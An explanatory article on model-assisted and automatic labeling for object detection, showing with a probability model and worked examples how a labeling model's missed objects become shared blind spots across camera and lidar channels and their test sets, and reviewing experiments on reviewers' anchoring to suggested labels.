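# Model-assisted pre-labeling and auto-labeling: how a model's errors become ground truth

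## How models propose labels and who checks them

An object detector is a program that takes an image or other sensor scan and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a class and a position. Engineers train it on examples for which the correct list already exists. These lists are the reference labels, usually called ground truth, and they count as true when someone trains or scores a model. People used to write nearly all of them by hand, but today a model often labels the data first. In pre-labeling, a labeling model proposes the labels and a person, the reviewer, accepts them, corrects them or adds to them. In auto-labeling, the model writes labels that few or no people will check. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, call AI-assisted labeling the standard workflow for large jobs. They attribute this to cost, because rare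 and dangerous situations turn up only in very large volumes of data, which are too expensive to label by hand.

In this example, an image from a camera behind a windshield shows ten road users: five cars, a parked van, a bus, two cyclists riding one behind the other, and a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, visible only from the chest up. A complete set of reference labels for this image has ten boxes.

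Suppose a detector finds eight of the ten objects and misses the pedestrian and the rear cyclist. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 80%. But a tester can only count objects that have a label. If the reference labels leave out the pedestrian, the detector's measured recall is eight out of nine, or 89%.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a proposed box matches the position of the true box. It divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the proposed box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels, the two boxes together cover 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. The proposed box would pass a test with a threshold of 0.5 but fail one with a threshold of 0.7.

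### Three ways a label can be wrong

A cyclist may carry the class "tram". The box around the bus may cut off its rear end. The pedestrian may have no box at all. These are the three errors that matter here: wrong class, misplaced box, missing object. (A labeling model can also put a box around a shadow, but the reviewer sees that box and can delete it.)

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that a wrong class is fairly easy to spot because the label visibly doesn't match the picture, but a misplaced box is less obvious. When they asked people to review model-made boxes on driving images without guidance, the reviewers tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the doubtful ones alone.

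A missing object is even harder to notice because nothing on the screen marks it. If the model draws nine boxes but none around a pedestrian, the reviewer can check all nine and still miss the pedestrian. To find the pedestrian, the reviewer has to search the whole image as if it had no labels, which is the work the proposals were supposed to save, and nothing in the image shows when the search is complete.

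Even research on reviewing can fail to measure whether reviewers catch missing objects. In an experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, participants could move and resize boxes, and their score was an average over the objects that already had one. The team did account for missing objects in the answer key, for which three members relabeled the experiment's 97 images from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. They removed 41 of the original 566 boxes and added 430, almost all for cars that were small, mostly hidden behind something else or cut off by the edge of the image. The original annotators may have skipped some of those cars on purpose, since datasets differ in how much of an object must be visible before it gets a box.

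### Drawing every box by hand

In the oldest workflow, a person opens the street image with nothing drawn on it and draws a box around every object. This person has a chance to catch all three errors because the task requires searching the image, though the KITTI figures suggest that this is not guaranteed.

Drawing boxes by hand is also slow. In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) cite a median of 42 seconds per box for the detection part of ImageNet, an earlier benchmark. Drawing the box took 25.5 seconds, checking it took 9, and checking whether any other objects still needed a box took 7.8, almost a fifth of the total. Kuznetsova and colleagues cut drawing to 7.4 seconds by having annotators click on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of the object. Their annotators also boxed all instances of one class in an image in a row, so they didn't need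 a separate check for missing objects.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed box

A person can judge a box faster than draw one. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, built a whole training scheme on this fact. It starts from images for which someone has listed the classes present ("bus", "cyclist") without marking where they are, and from a weak detector trained on those lists alone. Then it repeats a cycle:

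1. For each listed class, the detector picks its single best box in each image.
2. A reviewer answers yes or no: does this box fit an object of that class, with an IoU of at least 0.5?
3. A yes fixes the box, which joins the training set. A no rules out that box and every candidate that overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or more.
4. The detector trains again on all the boxes accepted so far, and the cycle starts over on the remaining images.

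Each answer took 1.6 seconds on average. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 classes, the scheme took 5.8 hours of human time, while drawing the boxes by hand would have taken 33 to 53 hours. The resulting detector reached a mean average precision (mAP, a score that rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms) of 45%, compared with 51% for one trained on hand-drawn boxes. Drawing by hand for only 5.8 hours would have produced a detector with an mAP of 30 to 33%. The reviewers were somewhat lenient, as 14.8% of their yes answers were wrong, compared with 8.5% of their no answers. Almost half of all mistakes involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the image.

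In the street image, the detector proposes a box around the front cyclist, the reviewer accepts it, and the search for cyclists ends without a box around the rear one. Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately chose one box per class per image, partly so that reviewers wouldn't have to answer whether they saw any more. A reviewer can therefore catch a wrong class or a misplaced box but cannot report a missing object, even after noticing one. The retrained detector may then learn from the omission, because its background examples come from the rest of the image and can include the rear cyclist.

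With the full PASCAL training set, a detector trained on a single hand-drawn box per class per image scored 55%, only slightly below the 57% scored by one trained on every hand-drawn box. But PASCAL images have only 2.4 boxes on average, and an image of a busy street has many more.

Google's Open Images V4 used the same idea at scale. Kuznetsova and colleagues report that about 10% of its training boxes, some 1.5 million, came from verification. They raised the required IoU to 0.7 and allowed up to four proposals for a class in an image. They also retrained the detector several times on the boxes accepted so far, which improved its proposals. Reviewers accepted 48% of the first detector's proposals and 70% of the final detector's. However, the acceptance rate covers only the boxes that reviewers saw, so it doesn't measure how many objects the detector missed.

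The team later dropped the method. Verification took 8.5 seconds per finished box, slightly longer than clicking the four points, and the verified boxes were less precise. Their average IoU with a fresh hand-drawn box was 0.77, compared with 0.87 between two hand-drawn boxes. Detectors trained on either kind performed equally well. Annotators drew all the remaining boxes by hand, including every box in the validation and test sets and those for which verification had failed.

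In Open Images, image classifiers suggested which classes might be present in each picture, people confirmed or rejected the suggestions, and annotators drew boxes only for confirmed classes. An expert check of more than 26,000 boxes found that annotators had boxed 98.2% of the instances of confirmed classes. Wrong classes and imprecise boxes each accounted for 1.1% of boxes. Two experts then searched 100 random images for classes that had no label. The confirmed labels covered only 43% of the classes present, or 59% excluding very small and heavily hidden objects. People had done the tasks they were given very well, and most of the missing classes were ones that no classifier had suggested. Open Images reduces the harm by also recording which classes a person has confirmed as absent, so a test can ignore the classes that nobody checked.

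### Correcting proposals and adding what is missing

Most pre-labeling today gives the reviewer more freedom. The reviewer sees the street image with the model's boxes already on it and may fix a class, move an edge, delete a box or draw a new one. This allows the reviewer to correct all three errors, but finding a missing object still requires searching the image without a prompt.

Adhikari and Huttunen (2020), in *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection*, give a formula for the reviewer's work. The reviewer must add (true objects) × (1 − recall) boxes and remove (detections) × (1 − precision), where precision is the share of proposed boxes that are right. If the model proposes nine boxes for the ten road users, eight of them correct and one around a shadow, the reviewer adds two boxes and removes one instead of drawing ten. Across three datasets and two detectors, they calculated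 savings from 3% to 76%. They simulated the reviewer from existing labels, so it finds every missing object, and the savings hold in practice only to the extent that a human reviewer does too.

*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far people fall short when they check a model's labels. The dataset contains 45,986 images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru. A detector trained on expert labels drew the first boxes, and volunteers were explicitly told to verify and adjust them, add missed vehicles and remove false ones. About five people worked on each image. Compared with expert labels, the combined result had 78.4% true positives, 5.9% false positives and 15.7% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of all boxes in either set, which would mean that the volunteers' labels lacked about one in six of the experts' boxes. Crowded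 traffic is hard to label in any case, so without a group of volunteers who worked unaided, we can't tell how much of this the proposals caused. Sharma and colleagues also sent more volunteers to images on which several detectors disagreed about the number of vehicles. This helps when one detector finds a vehicle that another misses, but not when they all miss it.

Meta's image model SAM 3 outlines every instance of whatever a short phrase names. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAM 3* how they built the model's training data. One model proposes a phrase, such as "cyclist", and another draws the candidate outlines. A reviewer accepts or rejects each outline, then separately checks whether every cyclist has one. If not, a person adds the missing outlines. The rear cyclist is much more likely to be labeled here than in the yes/no scheme of 2016. The pedestrian can be labeled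 only if a model proposes the phrase "pedestrian", which is the same weakness as in Open Images.

In later phases, Carion and colleagues gave both checks to language models they had trained on the reviewers' earlier answers, which roughly doubled the pace. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the outline check worked straight away, but the completeness check needed new human examples first. Missing objects seem to be the harder problem for automated checkers too.

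Proposals can also help annotators find more objects. In a video-labeling comparison by Carion and colleagues, annotators who started from model proposals ended up with 9% more tracked objects than those who started from the phrase alone, but took 40% longer. The procedure with proposals also included the completeness check, which may explain part of the gain. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which covers obstacles on city sidewalks, argues that missed instances become the exception when SAM 3 does the labeling, whereas they are the default for a tired human. It concedes that this holds only for categories the model recognizes from a text prompt.

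Many teams mix workflows within one dataset. For *CARD* (2026), a driving dataset about rough roads, people went through all frames to find those with a pothole or speed bump, then labeled 40% of those by hand. A detector trained on that part proposed boxes for the other 60%. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes a project in which a model labels traffic signs and a human then checks the labels, while people label map lanes by hand because no model does so reliably. In *nuReasoning* (2026), one expert reviews the proposals and a second audits the result, but the paper still states that verification reduces the labeling model's systematic biases without eliminating them.

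### Auto-labeling without review

In the last workflow, the model's boxes for the street image become the reference labels without human review, so nobody has a chance to catch any of the three errors. Carion and colleagues produced 1.4 billion outlines this way, with only other models checking them, and they name missing instances as the main weakness of such data. They used it for early training but left it out of the later stage that needed the best labels.

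Driving companies have a strong motive to label data this way because their fleets record far more than people could review. Their auto-labelers usually run offline, after the drive, when the software can use the whole recording. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), large annotation pipelines now use such models to reduce manual work, but human review of the output is slow because the errors are unpredictable. Some pipelines are only partly automated. The one in *DriveFoundry* (2026) automatically labels objects and their tracks through time, alongside human annotation and evaluation.

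### Channels and common causes

An automated vehicle often carries cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Low sun can blind a camera, heavy spray scatters laser light, and radar gives only a coarse shape. Engineers therefore build several perception systems, called channels, such as a camera detector and a lidar detector, so that one can compensate when another fails.

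The benefit depends on the channels failing independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in the other. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If they always miss the same people, both miss one in 100, and the second channel catches no pedestrians that the first one missed.

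A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from one shared cause. For example, two smoke alarms on the same electrical circuit both stop working when the fuse blows. In a vehicle, a shared power supply or computer is an obvious candidate, and safety standards call for developers to look for such causes. Shared labels are easier to overlook. Suppose a team labels each scene once and trains the camera and lidar detectors on the same boxes. If the labels miss a pedestrian behind a van, both detectors are trained to treat that pedestrian as background. A test set labeled the same way also omits the pedestrian, so missing them doesn't lower either detector's score. One missing box among millions does little harm, but if the labeling model consistently misses a kind of object or scene, the labels for it will be missing from every channel's training data and from the test set.

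## A probability model of how one missed object reaches every channel and its test

The effect of a labeling model's blind spot depends on how many objects stay unlabeled, what kind they are, and how often the channels detect them anyway. A short probability model connects these factors to the share of pedestrians that both channels miss, which is the most important number for a vehicle with two channels.

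### How an object ends up without a label

An object stays unlabeled if the labeling model misses it and the reviewer doesn't add it. Let m be the chance that the labeling model misses an object, and c the chance that a reviewer adds an object the model has missed. The share of objects that stay unlabeled is then

m(1 − c)

If the model misses 4% of objects and reviewers add half of those (c = 0.5), 2% stay unlabeled. In auto-labeling without review, c is zero, so the full 4% stay unlabeled.

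Because c applies only to objects the model has missed, a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to it. Those objects tend to be small, distant or partly hidden, and people overlook such objects too. A realistic value has to come from experiments on reviewers.

### What a missing label does in training

A detector scores many candidate regions of an image for how likely each is to contain an object. During training, a region that overlaps a labeled box closely enough counts as an object, and everything else counts as background. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, point out that the standard training loss therefore treats the absence of a box as proof that no object is there.

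For a background region, the penalty is −ln(1 − s), where s is the score the detector gives the region. If the pedestrian behind the van has no box, training treats the pedestrian as background, so a score of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 2.3. The more confidently the detector recognizes the pedestrian, the harder training pushes the score down. *Scalable, High-Quality Object Detection* (2014) suggested that missing labels make detectors too cautious and lower their recall.

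Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, explain how missing labels affect the training of Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector. The first stage picks out promising regions. It trains on a small random sample of background regions, such as 128 out of hundreds of thousands, so the sample rarely includes an unlabeled object. The second stage classifies the promising regions, many of which contain objects, so unlabeled objects have much more influence there. Training methods that concentrate on the detector's most confident mistakes make the problem worse, because a correctly recognized but unlabeled pedestrian is treated as one of those mistakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, consider two-stage detectors more robust to missing labels than faster one-stage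 detectors.

Yang and colleagues also found that, for the same number of lost labels, removing whole images did less damage than removing individual boxes from all images. An image with no labels drops out of training, but a partly labeled image trains the detector to treat the unlabeled objects as background. A training loss that treats regions without a box as unknown reduced the damage, but complete labels on fewer images still worked better.

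### What a missing label does in testing

When a channel detects an unlabeled pedestrian, the test counts a false alarm because the detection matches no label, but missing that pedestrian carries no penalty. If two channels have the same measured recall, the better one can therefore get a lower score because it detects more of the unlabeled pedestrians.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found signs of this penalty on KITTI. They had people relabel the dataset to include as many visible objects as possible, then scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. Grounding DINO, a general detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, rose from an mAP of 29% to 39%, probably because the new labels turned former false alarms into correct detections. Three detectors fine-tuned for the dataset fell from between 65% and 79% to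 about 27%, well below Grounding DINO. KITTI deliberately leaves some regions unlabeled and the new labels cover them, so the score changes don't measure the penalty alone. On the four datasets as a whole, relabeling left the ranking of detectors largely the same.

### An example with 10,000 pedestrians

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A test set contains 10,000 pedestrians. The labeling model misses 2% of the 9,700 ordinary ones and 60% of the 300 hard ones, such as the one behind the van who is visible only from the chest up. Reviewers add labels for half of the missed pedestrians in each group.

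| | Ordinary | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the labeling model | 194 | 180 | 374 |
| Added by reviewers | 97 | 90 | 187 |
| Still unlabeled | 97 | 90 | 187 |

An ordinary pedestrian has a 1% chance of staying unlabeled and a hard one has a 30% chance. Overall, 1.87% have no label.

The team labeled its training data the same way and trained both a camera detector and a lidar detector on it. Each channel detects 97% of the labeled pedestrians but only 20% of the unlabeled ones, because training taught it to treat pedestrians like the unlabeled ones as background. Within each group, the two channels fail independently.

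The tester sees only the 9,813 labeled pedestrians. Measured recall is 97% for each channel, and both channels miss the same 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of them, or about nine people.

The true figures include the 187 unlabeled pedestrians. Each channel detects 0.97 × 9,813 + 0.20 × 187 = 9,556 of the 10,000, so its true recall is 95.6%. Both channels miss the same nine labeled pedestrians as before, plus 0.80 × 0.80 × 187 = 120 unlabeled ones. That makes 129 joint misses, or 1.29%, about 14 times the measured rate.

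The recall of each channel is off by less than 1.5 percentage points, which few engineers would find alarming. The joint miss rate is off by so much more because both channels tend to miss the same pedestrians. The lidar detector misses 4.4% of all pedestrians but 29% of those the camera detector missed, because that group is much more likely to include the unlabeled ones. Even a team that knew the true recall of each channel would underestimate the joint miss rate if it assumed independence, because 4.4% squared is about 0.20%, less than a sixth of the true rate.

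The test also counts about 37 correct detections per channel as false alarms because the pedestrians are unlabeled. Checking every false alarm by eye could recover the 67 unlabeled pedestrians that at least one channel detected, but not the other 120, which both channels missed.

### A third channel and a larger test set

Suppose the team adds a radar detector trained on the same labels, with the same detection rates. If the channels missed pedestrians independently, all three would miss 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0027% of them, a rate 33 times lower than with two channels. Joint misses among labeled pedestrians fall by that much, from nine to fewer than one. Among unlabeled pedestrians they fall only from 120 to 96, because each new channel detects a fifth of those that the others missed. The true joint miss rate falls from 1.29% to 0.96%.

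For any number of channels k, let u be the unlabeled share, a the miss rate on labeled objects and b the miss rate on unlabeled ones. The measured joint miss rate is aᵏ, while the true rate is

(1 − u)aᵏ + u·bᵏ

With a = 0.03, the first term almost disappears after two or three channels, but with b = 0.8, the second shrinks slowly. Even with ten channels, all of them would miss about 20 of the 187, more than twice the nine joint misses in the test for two channels. This estimate assumes that the channels fail independently on unlabeled pedestrians. If they all miss the same 80%, extra channels don't help with those pedestrians.

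A larger test set does not reveal the problem either, because more data reduces random error but not the bias from missing labels. With nine joint misses among 9,813 labeled pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.17%. A test set 100 times as large narrows it to between 0.084% and 0.096%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 1.29%, and the narrower one makes the team more confident in the wrong number.

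Demand for very large test sets may make the problem worse. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated how many labeled images a team would need to show statistically that a perception system is safer than a human driver. Their most favorable estimate was 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Testing two fully independent channels separately would reduce this to 52 million images. But if the channels' errors have a correlation of just 0.01 (0 means they are unrelated, 1 that they always occur together), the number rises to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

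People can't label that many images by hand, so Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using the output of strong networks as stand-in labels, along with a moderate number of images that have real labels. If the strong networks miss the same objects as the channels, the test can reveal this only on the images with real labels.

### Changing the assumptions

The effect depends heavily on the detection rates. The rows of the table below differ only in their true rates. In every row, the test gives 97% recall for each channel and 0.09% joint misses.

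| Assumption | True joint misses | Compared with measured |
|---|---|---|
| Original example: channels detect 20% of unlabeled pedestrians | 1.29% | 14 times |
| Channels detect 80% of unlabeled pedestrians | 0.16% | 1.8 times |
| Labels are missing at random | 0.09% | equal |
| Channels detect 20% of hard unlabeled pedestrians and 97% of ordinary ones | 0.67% | 7 times |
| Same, but reviewers add 70% of missed ordinary pedestrians and 30% of missed hard ones | 0.90% | 10 times |
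| One channel has complete labels of its own and detects 97% of all pedestrians | 0.13% | 1.5 times |
| One channel has its own labels but detects only 70% of the 187 | 0.54% | 6 times |

If channels detect 80% of the unlabeled pedestrians, most of the effect disappears. This is realistic because a detector that has learned from thousands of labeled pedestrians may recognize an unlabeled one despite the contrary training signal.

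Random omissions do the least harm. Suppose a software fault deletes 187 boxes at random. The unlabeled pedestrians look like the labeled ones, so each channel detects 97% of them too, and the measured joint miss rate is correct. But each channel has about 181 correct detections counted as false alarms, compared with 37 in the original example. A team that judges its labels by the number of suspicious false alarms would therefore worry more about this fault than about the more harmful blind spot.

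Wu and colleagues deleted labels at random from PASCAL VOC and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. mAP on the test images fell from 81.3% to 76.8% with 30% of the labels deleted, and to 69.1% with half deleted. They also trained a version that ignored the regions around deleted boxes instead of treating them as background. With 30% of the labels deleted, this version reached 79.3%, so a little under half of the loss came from having fewer examples and the rest from treating the unlabeled objects as background.

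On the training images, the detector still reached an mAP of 84%, so it must have found many of the objects whose labels were missing. It gave them lower scores than labeled objects but higher scores than empty regions. Although mAP depends mainly on the order of the scores, a vehicle typically acts only on detections above a fixed threshold, and an unlabeled pedestrian may score below it. Wu and colleagues advise practitioners to adjust the threshold for each class. But if a team adjusts it on data with the same missing labels, each unlabeled pedestrian detected at a lower threshold counts as a false alarm, so the team will tend to set the threshold too high.

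These results suggest that the original example underestimates how often the channels detect the 97 ordinary pedestrians without labels, since 99% of ordinary pedestrians are labeled. If the channels detect those 97 at the normal rate and only the 90 hard ones at 20%, the true joint miss rate is 0.67%. Even that rate holds only if the 90 look different from the 210 hard pedestrians that have labels, as they might if reviewers add people in the shade but not people behind vans. If the two groups look alike, the channels can learn from the 210, and the situation is closer to Wu and colleagues' 30% experiment.

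It also matters which pedestrians the reviewers add, and a count of missing labels alone would not show this. If they add 70% of the missed ordinary pedestrians and 30% of the missed hard ones, 184 stay unlabeled, almost the same as before. But 126 of those are hard, up from 90, and the true joint miss rate rises to 0.90%.

Giving one channel its own unaided labels can remove most of the excess, but only if the people who make those labels find the pedestrians that the labeling model missed and the channel's sensor can pick them up. If hard pedestrians stay hard to detect and this channel finds only 70% of the 187, joint misses are still six times the measured rate. The test labels matter too. Suppose the camera detector has complete labels of its own and finds 97% of the 187, but the team scores both channels against the assisted labels. Ignoring real false alarms, the camera detector's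 measured precision is 98.1% and the lidar detector's is 99.6%, while their measured recall is the same. The team could easily conclude that the separate labels made the camera detector worse.

*VaLID* (2024) gives some evidence that a different source of training data helps. On KITTI, Grounding DINO found objects that specialized camera and lidar detectors had missed, although its boxes were less exact and it performed worse overall. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, since Grounding DINO also has a different design and far broader training.

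### Dependent errors in real detectors

The model gives the direction and form of the effect, but not its size in any real system. To estimate the size, a team would need the unlabeled share and the detection rate on unlabeled objects, and it can't calculate either from its own labels. The model also assumes one detection attempt per pedestrian, whereas a vehicle gets many images of the same person and may detect at 20 meters someone it missed at 40. It covers only one round of labeling and training, so it omits what happens when a trained channel becomes the next labeling model.

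*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls the correlation between failures the key factor in how much diverse components help. It adds that carefully planning how the channels are trained can make them more diverse, but it finds little practical advice on how to do this. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software for combining sensor data often assumes independent faults. That assumption can fail when a fault occurs before the data are combined, for example when images freeze or arrive late. Missing labels enter even earlier, before the channels are trained.

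Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for two channels with the same small failure rate p and an error correlation ρ. Both fail with a probability of about

ρp + p²

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures raises this to about 11 in a million. In the original 10,000-pedestrian example, the correlation is about 0.26 over all pedestrians but zero over the labeled ones, so a tester who measured it on the labeled data would find no dependence.

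Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters. The networks' errors had a correlation of 0.71 when both learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the network design made almost no difference. In a group of five networks that each misread about 9% of the letters, all five misread the same letter about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen. When networks were given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, the correlation was only about 0.24, which suggests that different sensors help more than different training images. But recognizing digits is much easier than detecting pedestrians, and the training labels had no blind spot. The experiments show that dependence is common, but they don't show how much of it comes from labels.

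Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide figures from real driving data. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of its 187,544 labeled objects each one found. From their results we can calculate what independence would predict:

| Labeled objects | Missed by camera detector | Missed by lidar detector | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
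|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The miss rates are high partly because many of the objects are distant and because a badly misplaced box counts as a miss. Distance makes detection harder for both sensors, which explains some of the dependence, but joint misses exceed the prediction even at close range. Most of that excess could come from objects that are hard for any sensor to see. Both detectors also learned from nuScenes labels, and the figures can't separate the labels' influence from the scene's. They can't be used to test the 20% assumption either, because Cao and colleagues counted only labeled objects.

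Camera and lidar detectors have partly different weaknesses, so two channels may not share every blind spot. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors. Whether the camera detectors found a pedestrian depended more on distance and apparent size, while the lidar detectors' success depended more on the pedestrian's speed. But all six did better when more of the pedestrian was visible, so someone who is mostly hidden is a problem for both kinds of sensor, and probably for the labeling model as well.

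No one seems to have published a measurement of how often channels detect the objects that their own labeling process left out, so the closest evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues' random deletions suggest a rate well above 20%, but a blind spot isn't random. Research on unlabeled categories suggests a lower rate. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) and *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) both report that detectors learn to suppress objects from such categories as background. The 2021 paper reduced this effect by pasting labeled objects onto backgrounds without unlabeled objects. Its detector, trained on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, then found many objects that COCO doesn't label, so treating unlabeled objects as background during training caused at least part of the suppression. A pedestrian behind a van falls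 between these cases, since the detector has seen many labeled pedestrians but perhaps very few in that position.

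## Experiments on people who review model suggestions

Experiments can estimate c, the chance that a reviewer adds an object the labeling model missed, when the experimenters know which suggestions are wrong. The simplest measure is undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. But undercorrection alone doesn't show that the suggestions caused the mistakes, because people also make mistakes without suggestions.

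Anchoring is the influence of a suggested answer on the answer a person gives. To measure it, experiments must compare reviewers with people who saw no suggestion. If reviewers accept 40% of wrong suggestions but would have made the same mistakes 35% of the time on their own, anchoring accounts for only five percentage points.

### Planted errors in cell images

In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) had ten pathology experts label microscope images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, starting from suggested labels. Each of the three tasks used 20 images. In the asthma task, the experts sorted cells from horses' lungs into five types that look clearly different. In the bleeding task, they assigned cells one of five grades for how much iron pigment the cells had absorbed, although the amount varies continuously. In the third task, they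 searched dog tumors for dividing cells, which are rare and hard to tell from similar cells.

The team created the suggestions by planting errors in the datasets' existing reference labels. It told the experts that a computer had generated the labels but didn't mention the errors. For dividing cells, it deleted 20% of the labels (149 cells) and added the same number of false labels elsewhere. It used a classifier's scores to sort both the deleted and the false labels by difficulty.

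| Deleted label | Experts marked the cell unaided | Experts restored it in review |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing cell, easy to spot | 66% | 41% |
| Dividing cell, medium | 43% | 26% |
| Dividing cell, hard to spot | 26% | 18% |
| Asthma cell | 84% | 78% |
| Bleeding cell | 28% | 10% |

The last column gives c for each kind of cell, ranging from 10% to 78%. The example with 10,000 pedestrians assumed 50%, which is within this range but higher than any value for dividing cells.

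The middle column shows how much of the loss comes from anchoring. Of 100 medium dividing cells, the experts missed 57 unaided and 74 in review, so the suggestions account for 17 of the misses and the difficulty of the task accounts for the rest. For the hard cells, the suggestions account for only eight misses out of 100, because the experts found few of these cells unaided. In review, the experts missed between 31% and 40% of the deleted dividing cells that they could find unaided.

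The false labels had a larger effect. Unaided, the experts had marked 14% of the most obvious non-dividing cells as dividing, 17% of the medium ones and 26% of the most convincing ones. In review, they kept 71%, 77% and 84% of the false labels on such cells, although a label is easy to delete. The false labels therefore raised acceptance by 57 to 60 percentage points across the three levels of difficulty.

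Wrong classes reduced the experts' accuracy less. In the asthma task, the experts corrected 78% of the cells whose type the team had changed. Without suggestions, they had classified 86% of the same cells correctly. In the bleeding task, where the team had raised some grades by one, the figures were 57% and 59%. The experts accepted many wrong grades, but they had got almost as many wrong without suggestions.

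Some of these percentages come from very few cells. In the asthma task, the team deleted only about one label in each of five images, so about three decisions could account for the gap between 84% and 78%. Marzahl and colleagues also report no significance tests for the planted errors. The results for dividing cells are more reliable because they are based on 149 deletions, 149 false labels and ten experts.

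### When review still leaves fewer gaps

A reviewer who restores few missing labels can still end up with more complete labels than someone who works by hand, because the model has already found most of the objects. Let h be the share of objects that an unaided person finds. By hand, 1 − h of the objects stay unlabeled. In review, m(1 − c) stay unlabeled, where m is the share that the labeling model misses, provided the reviewer keeps every correct suggestion. Review therefore leaves more gaps than labeling by hand only if

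m > (1 − h)/(1 − c)

This threshold is 58% for easy dividing cells, 77% for medium ones and 90% for hard ones. It is 73% for asthma cells and 80% for bleeding cells. So even with anchoring, these experts would produce more complete labels with a model that finds at least half of the cells of each kind than they would on their own.

In the pedestrian example, the labeling model missed 60% of the hard pedestrians. If people found those pedestrians as often as the experts found medium dividing cells, reviewers would leave 44% of them unlabeled, compared with 57% for people working unaided. But people are probably much better at finding pedestrians. Suppose an unaided person finds 95% of the hard ones and a reviewer labels 80% of those the model missed. The miss rate above which suggestions do harm then falls to 25%, and review leaves 12% of the hard pedestrians unlabeled, compared with 5% by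 hand. This threshold is lower when people are better at the task.

Adding people also helps less in review than in labeling by hand, because all reviewers start from the same suggestions. If a model misses 60% of the medium dividing cells and people overlook cells independently of each other, two people per image leave about a third of the cells unlabeled with either method. Three people leave 19% unlabeled by hand and 24% in review. The independence assumption makes both methods look better than they are, because people tend to miss the same hard cells.

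### Speed, agreement and a better classifier

The suggestions saved a lot of time in two of the three tasks. The average time per image fell from 338 to 111 seconds for dividing cells and from 106 to 15 seconds for asthma cells. In the bleeding task it fell only from 51 to 45 seconds, which was not significant. Marzahl and colleagues suggest that an expert can check the asthma labels at a glance but has to estimate each bleeding grade anew.

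Agreement with the reference labels rose in all three tasks, from 0.43 to 0.70 for dividing cells, from 0.73 to 0.84 for asthma and from 0.47 to 0.59 for bleeding. This gain is harder to interpret because the suggestions were copies of the reference labels with some errors added. An expert who changed nothing would have matched the reference wherever the team had not added an error.

We can estimate how an annotator would have scored on dividing cells by accepting every suggestion unchanged. The 149 deletions were 20% of the reference labels, so the reference had about 745. The suggestions kept the other 596 and added 149 false ones, so the two sets share 596 of 894 distinct labels, or 67%. If the agreement score works roughly like this overlap, an annotator who accepted everything would have achieved most of the rise from 0.43 to 0.70. The reference labels are also other experts' opinions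 on a contested question, so some of the increase may be deference to those opinions.

A real labeling model would not have this advantage, since its suggestions wouldn't be copied from the labels used to score the reviewer. Its suggestions could still raise accuracy if they were good enough. The experiment shows how experts respond to suggestions that are 80% right, but not whether a particular model reaches that level.

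The assisted round also always came second. The two-week break should have weakened any memory of the images, but the experts had already practiced the task and the software. Practice probably accounts for some of the gain in speed and agreement. It should also have helped the experts find deleted cells, so the experiment may understate anchoring.

The team then trained a classifier to tell dividing cells from others. When trained on one unaided expert's labels, it reached an average accuracy of 84%, with a range of 74% to 87% across experts. With one assisted expert's labels, it reached 90%, with a range of 89% to 90%. Combining the labels of several unaided experts gave 87% on average, which was still lower than with one assisted expert's labels.

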